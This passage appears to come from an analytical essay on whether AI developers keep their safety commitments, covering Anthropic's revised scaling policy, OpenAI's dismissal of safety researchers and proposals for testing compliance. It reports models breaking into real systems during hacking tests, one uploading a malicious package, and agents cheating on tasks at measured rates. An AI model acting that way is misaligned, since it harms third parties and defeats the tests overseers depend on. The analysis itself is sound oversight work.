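The timing is also a reason for suspicion. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, defined as the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to argue that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 and kept only a higher one. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, so it had done some of the required work anyway.

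People disagree about how binding Anthropic's old policy was. Williams and Freund note that it let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, but accepts that it was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. A critic replying to the post reports hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. If that is right, Anthropic got some of the credit for a binding promise while remaining free to change the policy.

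Williams and Freund at first criticized the change but later saw it more favorably. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and it must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks its models are safe enough to use. They prefer this openness to a promise the company would probably not have kept. They worry that other developers will weaken their own commitments without publishing similar reports.

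Under the new policy, Anthropic will follow some of its stronger recommendations if it is confident that competitors are doing the same. This reverses the old default, which was to start with strong safeguards and relax them if others fell behind. It also makes outside monitoring more important, because without it Anthropic can hardly be confident about what other companies do internally.

Anthropic has kept some of its new promises early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, ahead of a January 2027 target. Anthropic judged success by comparing the system's findings with those of the outsiders it pays to find such flaws. That is a reasonable measure, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

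### The first big threshold

Anthropic's policy faced a larger test in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected doublings as well as observed ones.

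At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work, search the logs for signs of trouble and have an outsider review its Risk Reports. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves is only a recommendation for the industry, though Williams and Freund say it was a commitment under the earlier policy.

Anthropic had argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, since an admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Its admission in November fits that argument, because the consequences of admitting it had become less severe. But the admission appeared in a filing for a share sale, and a company that misleads investors can be sued, so securities law may have done more than the safety policy to bring it about.

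### Disclosures, a delay and three dismissals

The scorecards do not cover everything companies did, or failed to do, about safety in 2026. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

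The disclosures count in Anthropic's favor, although they reveal a serious failure in how it ran the tests. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar break-in, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had too. The number of disclosed incidents is a poor guide to which company is safest, because a company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them will appear worse than one that doesn't. The Toxics Release Inventory may have had the same problem.

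Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is also evidence of good faith, since no existing commitment seems to have required it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime. The delay may give the company useful time to improve its security, but it adds little to the time everyone else has to prepare.

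OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October is harder to judge. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that the company said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute that and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

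Outsiders can't tell whose account is right without seeing the messages. OpenAI may have enforced a confidentiality rule of the kind most companies have or, if the researchers are right, punished the kind of contact with outside evaluators that voluntary commitments depend on. The researchers also fear that what the company has said about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's framework 25% for encouraging people to speak up, because it mentioned a whistleblower policy without a promise not to retaliate.

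Measurements of how models behave don't show whether developers have kept their commitments. The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google has one safety framework, so the framework can't explain that difference. A developer's model could cheat rarely or often whether or not the developer kept its commitments.

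### What a real test would need

Researchers would need a comparison group to find out whether commitments change conduct. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed at Seoul nor published frameworks, but they operate under different laws and in a different market from most of the companies that did. Comparing companies with their own past would be more useful. Amazon and Meta, for example, joined the Frontier Model Forum only in May 2024. Researchers could use Wang and colleagues' 30 questions to assess documents from before and after that date, and check whether the two companies improved faster than those that stayed out. Two companies are too few to prove much, but the study would take little work because many of the documents are already public.

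A randomized experiment would give stronger evidence. There are too few developers to divide into groups, but they release many models, which could be divided instead. Suppose ten companies each release four models in a year. An outside body could choose 20 of the 40 at random, tell the companies which ones, and repeat the safety tests on them. As in Gujarat, it would also have to repeat the tests on some of the other models without warning, to learn how accurate the companies' reports are when they don't expect a check. If a company responded by testing all its models more carefully, the experiment would understate the benefit of checking.

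Researchers would also need to measure outcomes instead of paperwork. They could record how many hours a skilled tester takes to get past a model's safeguards, whether hired hackers can access its weights, or how many days pass between a model crossing a threshold and the promised safeguards taking effect. The same outsiders would have to run the tests at every company to make the results comparable.

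Outsiders need access to check whether companies have kept their commitments, and companies have promised little of it. All 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero on letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. About once a year, Anthropic has an outsider review whether it followed its procedures, but not whether the safeguards worked.

Evaluators would need dated records of test results and release decisions, including those for models that only the company's staff use. Raising a threshold from 20 to 25 points after a model has scored 24 is very different from raising it a year earlier for unrelated reasons, but the published policy would look the same.
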